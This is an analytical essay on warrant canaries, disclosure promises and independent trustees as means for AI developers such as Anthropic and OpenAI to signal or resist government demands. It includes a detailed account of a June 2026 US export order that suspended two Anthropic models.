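Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance of receiving a secret order in any year. If an order arrives, the canary has a 90% chance of lapsing, not 100%, because the company might be afraid to let it lapse or a judge might forbid it to. If no order arrives, the canary still has a 5% chance of lapsing by accident, perhaps because somebody forgot to update it or redesigned the website.

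Over 10,000 such years, an order arrives in 200, and the canary lapses in 180 of those. It also lapses by accident in 490 of the other 9,800. Since 180 of the 670 lapses follow an order, a missing canary means about a 27% chance of an order. This is up from 2%, but an accident is still the more likely explanation. If the company takes more care and cuts accidental lapses to 0.5%, there are only 49 accidents, and the chance of an order rises to 180 out of 229, or about 79%.

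A canary that is still up is also evidence that no order has arrived. In the first example, the canary survives in 9,330 of the 10,000 years, and an order has arrived in only 20 of those, so the chance of an order falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

Readers can lower the accident rate themselves by waiting. If a company corrects nine out of ten accidental lapses within a month, only 0.5% of years without an order have an accidental lapse longer than a month. A canary missing that long therefore also means about a 79% probability of an order. Riseup's silence lasted three months after the update was due, which was much stronger evidence than the first missed deadline.

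A lapse in Riseup's original canary also didn't show whether an order was grave or routine, and more careful updating could not fix this. Suppose that grave orders arrive in 2% of years and routine gagged ones in another 10%, that the canary lapses 90% of the time after either, and that accidental lapses still occur in 0.5% of the remaining years. Over 10,000 years, there would be 180 lapses after grave orders, 900 after routine ones and 44 by accident. A missing canary would almost certainly mean that some order had arrived, but the chance that it was a grave one would be only 16%.

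Companies were often careless with their canaries. EFF and four partners started Canary Watch in 2015 to track them, and it grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in a year. When the partners closed it in 2016, EFF wrote that canaries had often gone without updates or appeared days or weeks late. Some moved to another address, changed their wording slightly, or vanished and came back unchanged. This caused many false alarms, and checking was hard to automate because almost every canary had its own format.

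Pinterest gave the clearest signal. It had published "National Security: 0" every quarter since 2013, then in 2015 switched to reporting a range of 0–249. EFF said this strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, but that nobody could be certain while gags remained in force.

### Twitter's lawsuit and Australia's ban

In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013 and asked for permission to publish it. Twitter wanted to give exact numbers, including zero where true, or narrow bands starting at 1, such as 1–24 for all demands together. The FBI replied that the draft contained classified information. It would let Twitter say that the demands affected only a tiny percentage of users, but would not let it publish the figures. Twitter sued in October 2014.

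The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in March 2023, almost nine years after Twitter submitted the draft. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US free speech law, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They relied mainly on classified statements that Twitter's lawyer was not allowed to see, even though he had passed his background check. In its public evidence, the FBI argued that exact figures would show hostile groups which services were safe to use, and that other companies would want to publish the same details, which together would reveal where the government was and was not looking. The Supreme Court declined to review the Ninth Circuit decision, which EFF called disappointing and dangerous.

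The ruling doesn't ban canaries. Twitter was gagged because it had received demands, so the court did not decide whether a company that has received none may say so. The case also didn't involve compelled lies, since nobody was trying to make Twitter publish a false statement. But the court accepted that foreign adversaries could learn something harmful from whether a company had received a particular kind of order. The government could make the same argument against removing a canary, and the company would again have to respond to evidence it could not read.

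Since 2015, Australia has made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to reveal that a warrant for a journalist's communications records exists or that none exists. The offence covers only that type of warrant, although the Daily Dot described canaries as prohibited in Australia. If a legislature did the same for orders to AI developers, a canary would be illegal from its first publication, and a developer could not wait for an order and then argue that the state cannot compel it to lie.

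### What AI developers publish now

AI developers already report on government demands, but they count requests for customers' data. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 2 requests for the content of users' conversations, 20 for other account data and 7 to preserve data. It had received one request in the second half of 2024 and none in the first half of 2025. Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 794 for the first half of 2026.

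Both companies use the bands for national security demands. Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2023 and again for 2024, and OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025. On EFF's reading, both have received at least one demand, but GitHub's cautious reading would make the bands uninformative. Pinterest's change was informative because readers could compare the band with an earlier zero, but the bands Anthropic has published since its second report offer no such comparison. Anthropic also publishes this figure only once a year, with a year's delay, so a demand that arrives in 2026 will not affect its reports before 2027, and will not affect them at all if the year's total is below 100.

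Google has reported national security letters in ranges since 2013, and its reports are also about users' data. None of the three companies regularly states that no government has secretly obtained its model weights or made it weaken a safeguard or deploy a model. A company could receive such an order without any change to these reports, so they don't work as canaries for safety commitments.

### Designing a canary for an AI developer

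An AI developer's canary should exclude requests for user data. OpenAI receives hundreds of these requests every six months, some with gag orders, so a canary that covered them would have lapsed long ago for reasons unrelated to safety.

Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, offers a better model. Since 2019 it has published a few statements about its own conduct, quoted in Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*. For example, it states that it has never handed over its encryption keys, and never weakened its encryption at the request of law enforcement or anyone else. The word "request" matters for AI developers, because a statement that denied only complying with orders would remain true even if the developer had given in to a private threat.

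A developer could publish a separate line for each thing it fears, in wording that never changes:

| Subject | Possible wording | What makes the wording difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | "We have not given any government the weights of a model that we decided to withhold." | Military networks already run some of the developer's models, so a denial that covered all weights would be false |
| Safeguards | "We have not weakened any safeguard below our published policy at a government's request." | The policy must list its exemptions, since some trusted users may already work without classifiers |
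| Deployment | "We have not released or run a model against our own safety judgement at a government's request." | The developer could quietly revise its judgement under pressure and keep the line |

Separate lines would prevent the confusion that followed Reddit's silence. They would also increase the legal risk, because if only one line disappeared, the public could infer almost exactly what the government had asked for.

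How often a canary should be signed depends on how quickly the harm can happen. An order that arrives at a random moment stays hidden until the next signing date, on average six weeks with a quarterly canary and about two weeks with a monthly one. Copying a model's weights can take less than a day, so neither would warn anyone in time. Retraining a model to drop its refusals takes longer, and a monthly canary might lapse before the new model was ready. EFF's advice to leave months for a court ruling makes sense for disputes over customers' records, but it would remove this chance of an early warning. A developer could ask a court to approve its canary before any order arrives, as Twitter tried with its report, but Twitter waited almost nine years for an answer.

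The signatories should be the people who would know of an order: the chief executive, the head of security who controls the weights, and the official responsible for the safety policy. Requiring all three makes a false statement less likely. If each has an independent 60% chance of refusing to sign a lie, the canary lapses after 60% of orders with one signatory and about 94% with three (1 − 0.4³). But three people are also more likely to miss a deadline. If each does so by accident 1% of the time, accidental lapses rise from 1% to about 3%. On the earlier assumption of a 2% yearly chance of an order, the probability that a missing canary means an order then falls from 55% to 39%. Named deputies and a fixed date would prevent most accidental lapses.

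Classification could defeat all of this without anyone forcing the company to lie. People may see classified information only if they have clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. The government could deal with a few cleared engineers and tell them not to inform the signatories, who would go on signing a false statement in good faith. If the signatories are also cleared, refusing to sign could look like unauthorised disclosure, and few people would risk prosecution to send a signal the public might not understand.

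*Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* suggests building the alert into the product so that it depends less on signatories. For example, a developer could have its public service automatically publish a fingerprint of the model and classifiers in use, so that outsiders would notice a change. To prevent the alert, the government would have to object to that design in advance or order the company to falsify its own system. But the fingerprint would reveal nothing about a copy running on a military network, where an agency would most likely want a model without safeguards.

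Officials could also require developers to drop their canaries as a standard condition of classified work. A developer that signed such a contract would stop publishing its canary immediately, whether or not anyone had demanded weights or weaker safeguards. If every developer with a classified contract did the same, a missing canary would show only that the company works for the government, which the public usually knows already.

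## Promises to disclose and the export order of June 2026

Canaries are for orders that a company may not talk about. When no gag order applies, a developer can use a disclosure trigger, which is a promise made in advance to announce what a government has demanded. This commits the developer to disclosure before its executives face pressure from officials and commercial reasons to keep quiet. The closest thing to a test is the US order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had not promised to announce such an order, but it announced this one within hours.

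### What three safety frameworks promise to publish

Anthropic promises the most disclosure. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards on them. It must keep to those safeguards or disclose "noteworthy changes and deviations", including temporary ones, usually in the next report. Switching off a classifier on officials' orders would presumably count. But a report can leave out the 30 days before publication, so a change made at the start of that period might not be disclosed until about seven months after it happened. Anthropic would have to explain how the change affected risk but not who had asked for it.

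The policy contains one trigger with a clear event and deadline. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Giving a model to an agency does not trigger this requirement.

Anthropic can also leave material out of the public reports to comply with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. A new redaction on national security grounds would therefore work a little like a canary, though readers couldn't tell whether it hid an order to drop a safeguard or a routine detail about classified work. None of the five changes Anthropic made to the policy on 8 July, a week after the June dispute ended, deals with government orders.

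OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings about severe risks with each frontier release, so it might never publish findings about a model that it gave only to a government agency. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. It did not promise to acknowledge adjustments made for a government. A separate governance framework (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company meets new legal duties in California and the EU, some of which require publication.

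Google DeepMind's (2025) main promise is that it would aim to inform the appropriate authorities if a model crossed a critical threshold and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes this as a qualified commitment. Telling the authorities makes sense if the danger comes from criminals or a malfunction, but it doesn't help when the authorities are the ones asking for the model. Under the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the section on governance as thin and outside accountability as limited.

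### How to write a disclosure trigger

A clause that covered government demands might read like this:

> If a government orders or asks us to release, withdraw, hand over or alter a model, or to change a safeguard, and we would not otherwise have done so, we will publish that fact within 24 hours. If it wants a model released or handed over, we will publish before we comply. We will name the authority, the models, the legal power it cited and our decision. If the law forbids us to publish any of this, we will publish the rest, ask a court to lift the ban, and inform whichever congressional committees the law allows.

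The words "or asks" extend the clause to private pressure that never becomes an order. Because developers that test models with government agencies receive requests all the time, the clause applies only when the company would not otherwise have acted. Executives could persuade themselves that they would have acted anyway. To make this harder, the official responsible for the safety policy could write down the company's view as soon as the government first raises the matter.

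A promise to disclose needs different deadlines for different demands. If officials want a model withdrawn, the company can announce it the next day, because the model can be put back. If they want a copy of the weights, the company has to announce it before handing them over, because the copy is permanent. A government that wanted secrecy would then need a gag order or classification, and the developer would be back to relying on a canary.

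Disclosing to Congress as well as the public is useful because members of Congress can ask for evidence that a company never sees. The promise needs an exception for classified matter, since it can't excuse a company from criminal law, but the exception should cover only the classified details. A broad exception for "national security" would make the promise nearly useless, because officials would describe almost any demand that way.

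Enforcement is a weak point. The Federal Trade Commission can punish US companies for deceptive promises, but it belongs to the same government that made the demand. State attorneys general might act instead. The company's board could also repeal the clause, perhaps at an official's suggestion, so the clause should require the company to announce any repeal.

### The order and its legal basis

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable was released for general use and had classifiers to block hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

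Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials then spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. It did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign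 person' wherever located".

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreign residents of the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it notify a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

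Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Fable's users never received the model; they sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence,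 but found no precedent for using that worry to require licences for all foreigners worldwide.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who also doubted the government's case under the Defense Production Act, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which probably left the court little to decide. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore face the same legal uncertainty.

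### What each side disclosed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, gave the time the company received the order, the models affected and its decision to comply. Anthropic reported that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. It had seen a demonstration of someone getting Fable to identify a few minor, known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. It also objected to recalling a widely used product over a narrow weakness.

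That covers most of what the sample clause requires, but the statement did not name the Commerce Department or the legal powers, and it left out the 90-minute ultimatum. Journalists reported these details within days. The clause would have given Anthropic 24 hours from the 1 p.m. call, so the company might not have published sooner. The order's existence could not have stayed secret anyway, because customers around the world lost a product that evening.

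The government published neither the order nor its reasons, though a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's version on X. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that they acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute.

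Other reasons came out through leaks. In the letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick mentioned the risk of military intelligence use in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to worries that an organisation had already given China access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, add that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list for Mythos after officials approved 111. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

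If those reports are right, Anthropic's first public statement answered only part of the government's case. A disclosure trigger can't do better, because a company can publish only what officials have told it. Congress was better placed to find out the rest. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick 12 questions, including when officials first raised their concerns, whether they had given the company the facts and time to fix the problem, and whether rival models had the same abilities. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

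### Why the controls ended

The publicity and the private talks both began at once. By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos go to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" with the company in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The exemption also covered foreign staff at the partners and at Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

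The terms suggest that the private talks mattered more. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Yet when the company had tested the technique on older and weaker models, they could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could also produce the single working demonstration of an attack. By Anthropic's own account, then, the new classifier mainly blocked routine defensive work, which the company accepted to get its product back.

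Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious weaknesses, its reports on misuse before publication, and computing power for government research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

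Publicity may still have limited what officials could demand. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The government settled for a fix to one known bypass technique. Outside experts had publicly called its reaction excessive, and their criticism may have made it easier to drop the larger demand. Nobody has published a record of the talks that would show whether it did.

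Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at any time. He describes the result as an uneasy truce.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished access framework

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

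OpenAI disclosed the request although no clause required it to, but the announcement put little pressure on officials. There was no order to challenge in court, and no customer had lost anything because the model was not yet on sale. People who signed letters about Fable were defending a product they had used for three days, and GPT-5.6 had no such users. Officials who make their requests before launch can get much the same restriction with far less protest.

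Officials had set up a channel for such requests. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and work with it to choose the first outside users. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government may do with a model during that period, or on what grounds it asks for a delay.

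The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

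The sample clause would miss a developer that had agreed to the framework months earlier, because granting access would then be a routine step the company had already chosen. The clause should also require the developer to publish any standing agreement that gives a government access to unreleased models or a say over releases. Anthropic's published summary of its June commitments is a start, but it does not show whether officials get a supervised test or a copy of the weights.

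### A demand for more restriction

In February the Pentagon had demanded fewer limits on Claude, but Lutnick wanted the June order to reduce the number of people with access to it. The order did not threaten any conditional safety commitment, because Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to keep a model on sale. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but it objected that this order did not meet those standards.

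The June case makes disclosure look more powerful than it would be for a developer trying to keep safeguards in place against the state, which is a quite different problem. When a product is withdrawn, the people affected notice immediately, and they include paying customers and security teams with a reason to complain. If an agency takes a copy of an unreleased model, no service stops and only a few people in the company need to know. Any harm would come later, possibly to people who never learn how it happened. A disclosure trigger matters much more in that case because it may be the only way the news gets out, but far fewer people would have an immediate reason to object.

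Export controls can't directly make a company supply a model, since they only forbid transfers without a licence, but officials could still use them to support a demand for release. If an agency wanted a model without its safeguards, officials could hint that the commercial version might need a licence again. The developer would then have to weigh its promise against the loss of its main product.

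### The political price of being seen to act

Disclosure puts pressure on a government through audience costs, which here means the political damage officials suffer when people see what they have done. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 for a slightly different situation. He argued that public threats are more believable than private ones because leaders who back down from a public threat look weak at home. Making a demand public can therefore push officials in both directions, since it increases the political damage from going ahead and from retreating.

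Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency would gain 20 from taking a model but lose 10 to delay and legal trouble, and another 20 if the public found out. If it could take the model in secret, it would come out 10 ahead. If it knows that the developer will publish any such demand, taking the model would leave it 10 worse off (20 − 30), so it quietly drops the idea and loses nothing. Now suppose that the developer has already published the demand, and that the agency would lose 15 by visibly retreating. Taking the model would still leave it 10 worse off, but retreating would leave it 15 worse off, so it takes the model.

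On these assumptions, a disclosure trigger works best when officials know about it early enough to withdraw a demand privately. The 24 hours in the sample clause give them that chance. But officials could then make any number of private demands without consequence, provided they withdrew them in time. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing each year how many demands officials had made and then dropped.

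The size of the audience costs in June is hard to judge. Besides the letters and the lawsuit, some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. At the July hearing, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee criticised policy made through private letters to single companies, and a Republican asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler was defending a budget request that would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Congress could have punished him by refusing the request, but he showed no sign of regretting the order. Being seen to act also helped the bureau, because other AI companies were part of the audience and now took the threat of a licence requirement seriously.

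Officials often have good reasons for secrecy. If Anthropic had published Amazon's method as soon as it learned of it, hackers would have had the method before Anthropic had a fix. Security researchers normally report such weaknesses privately first. Evidence that China had reached Mythos might have come from a source that publication would expose. Even confirming that a government wants a particular unreleased model would show foreign spies which one to steal. These are good reasons to withhold evidence and technical detail for a time, and the sample clause does not require disclosing either. They are weaker reasons for hiding an order from the public, and weaker still for not telling the company what the threat was.

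Publicity can also harden a dispute, as it seems to have done after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms in February. In June, an administration source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the weakness as isolated, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. This complaint was as much about the private conversations before the order as about the public statement after it. The publicity did not prevent a deal. The two sides kept meeting almost daily while they argued in public, and they settled within three weeks.

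A developer can lower this risk by keeping its announcements plain and factual. Under the sample clause, an announcement names the authority, the models, the legal power and the company's decision, and doesn't argue about whether the officials are right. Anthropic's June statement was mostly argument. A bare notice on a standard form would give officials less to resent, and a promise made long before any dispute would let the company say truthfully that it publishes such a notice every time.

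## Independent trustees at Anthropic and OpenAI

A promise to disclose depends on executives keeping it even when their main product is at stake. Trustees may be more reliable because they have some power over the company but lose no money when it does badly. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body of such trustees, created mainly to stop investors from pushing safety aside. Resisting a government is at best a secondary use.

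### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic noted that directors tend to put shareholders' returns first because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, but that status gives the public no way to hold them to it. Anthropic therefore created a special share, Class T, for the Trust alone. It carries no right to profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of five directors. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years.

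Anthropic went public in November 2026 and kept the arrangement. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this majority is four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single Class F share owned jointly by Anthropic's seven founders carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can decide those seats themselves. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

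The Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, "in consultation with Anthropic". They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Four places are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank
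- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on defence

The trust's fifth seat has been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

None of Anthropic's four current trustees made a career in AI safety. The original five included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, but he left in 2024. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the present Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because trustees will resist a dangerous demand only if they recognise the danger. Fontaine and Stubbs probably understand military requests better than most AI researchers would, but they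 may also be more sympathetic to them.

The Trust has not always had the board majority that Anthropic promised it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May. The Trust had still not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. His resignation left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted Amodei when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

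A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and raised the required majority as the Trust gained power. It did not publish the terms for years. loops found no such override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the Trust. Employees have a separate class of shares, Class E, that votes on only a few matters.

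This could help a government, because executives who wanted to comply could try to remove trustees who objected. But on Mowshowitz's reading, they would need employees to agree, and AI company employees have often been more willing than their managers to resist military demands. The employee vote may protect the Trust better than the size of the required majority does.

### What OpenAI agreed with two states

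Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had some authority over its reorganisation in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the company's shares, then worth some $130 billion. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation therefore has a large financial stake in the company it supervises.

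The attorneys general secured several terms on safety. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings. When the terms took effect, almost every other Foundation director sat on both boards, and OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not. The company must also tell Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

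Another term requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. If officials threaten to cancel contracts unless a company drops a safeguard, OpenAI's directors are therefore not supposed to count the lost revenue, whereas Anthropic's directors may weigh it against the public benefit. In practice, OpenAI's directors could argue that losing the revenue would hurt the mission, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that this was an excuse.

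These terms are not permanent. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made a stock-market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify them. The terms also did not prevent OpenAI from accepting "all lawful purposes" in its Pentagon contract four months later. The committee's clearest power is over releases, and it is doubtful whether that covers a contract that lets an existing customer do more with a model.

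OpenAI's history shows the limits of a formal right to dismiss people. In November 2023 its nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but the company depended on its staff and Microsoft to keep working.

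### A formal order, step by step

Suppose a US agency issues a valid order for the weights of a model that Anthropic has decided not to release.

1. The order binds the company. The Trust is a shareholder, so it isn't a party.
2. Anthropic's executives inform the board. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic must also notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. If the order is classified, trustees without clearance may learn nothing useful.
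3. The trustees can urge the board to refuse. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out.
4. If the board decides to comply, the trustees can replace the directors they elect. The new majority can then replace the chief executive.
5. The new directors and the new chief executive face the same order and the same penalties.

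The directors also have legal duties that give them reason to comply. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, lets a company protect its directors from damages for careless decisions but not for knowingly breaking the law. In a 2011 case about a mining company's safety violations, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Anthropic's public purpose doesn't change this, because a public benefit corporation may pursue its purpose only by lawful means. A director who openly defied a valid order could face a shareholder lawsuit as well as prosecution.

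Directors have more room to resist an order of doubtful validity. A director who relies in good faith on a lawyer's advice that an order is invalid is not knowingly breaking the law, although the company may still have to pay if the lawyer is wrong. Trustees could therefore elect directors willing to challenge an order that others would accept, though the company would normally have to comply while it sued. The June export order might have been an occasion for such a challenge, but Anthropic negotiated and left the lawsuit to a customer.

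At OpenAI, the same order would go to OpenAI Group. The Safety and Security Committee could tell the company to hold the model back, and the Foundation could replace every director. But the committee's authority comes from the company's own rules and an agreement with two states, and a valid federal order outranks both. The main difference from Anthropic is that the two states' attorneys general could ask questions in public and perhaps go to court. They answer to voters in their own states, and the president cannot dismiss them.

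### Threats that fall short of an order

Trustees can help more when officials only threaten a company. The company is free to refuse a request, accept worse treatment and sue over it, so its response depends on whether the people in charge want to refuse.

The usual argument for trustees is that a penalty on the company doesn't hurt them. In the earlier example, a company that valued its commitment at 40 gave in to a credible threat of losses of 60. Trustees who value the commitment equally but count only a quarter of the company's losses would weigh a loss of 15 against 40 and refuse. They would refuse as long as they counted less than two thirds of the losses (40 / 60).

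Threats to the company's revenue may well sway even trustees who own no shares. Anthropic argues in its explanation of the Trust that "our ability to do effective safety research depends on building frontier models". A trustee who believes this will treat a threat to revenue as a threat to the mission. Having no shares removes the personal motive to give in, but trustees could still be persuaded that the company must survive to do good, which is the argument executives would make anyway.

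The law gives trustees and directors some freedom to refuse. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that ordinary directors could not have rejected the offer out of distrust for him, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's board could turn down a profitable contract that required it to drop a safeguard.

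The law does much less to punish a board for giving in to a government. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock (about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November) can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. But the directors win if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and not so foolish that no sensible person would approve it. Giving in to a government that threatens to close off a large part of the business would easily meet that standard. The Trust's single share is not enough for it to bring such a suit by itself.

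The trustees' real sanction is to replace people, which takes time. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days in February, and officials gave it 90 minutes in June. Both times, the company would have answered before the trustees could elect a new director, let alone a new chief executive. The threat of replacement therefore has to deter executives from giving in. That would require the trustees to say beforehand which concessions would be grounds for dismissal, ideally in public so that officials would know too. Neither company's trustees have published such a list. In February, Amodei refused the Pentagon himself, so the Trust did not have to overrule him.

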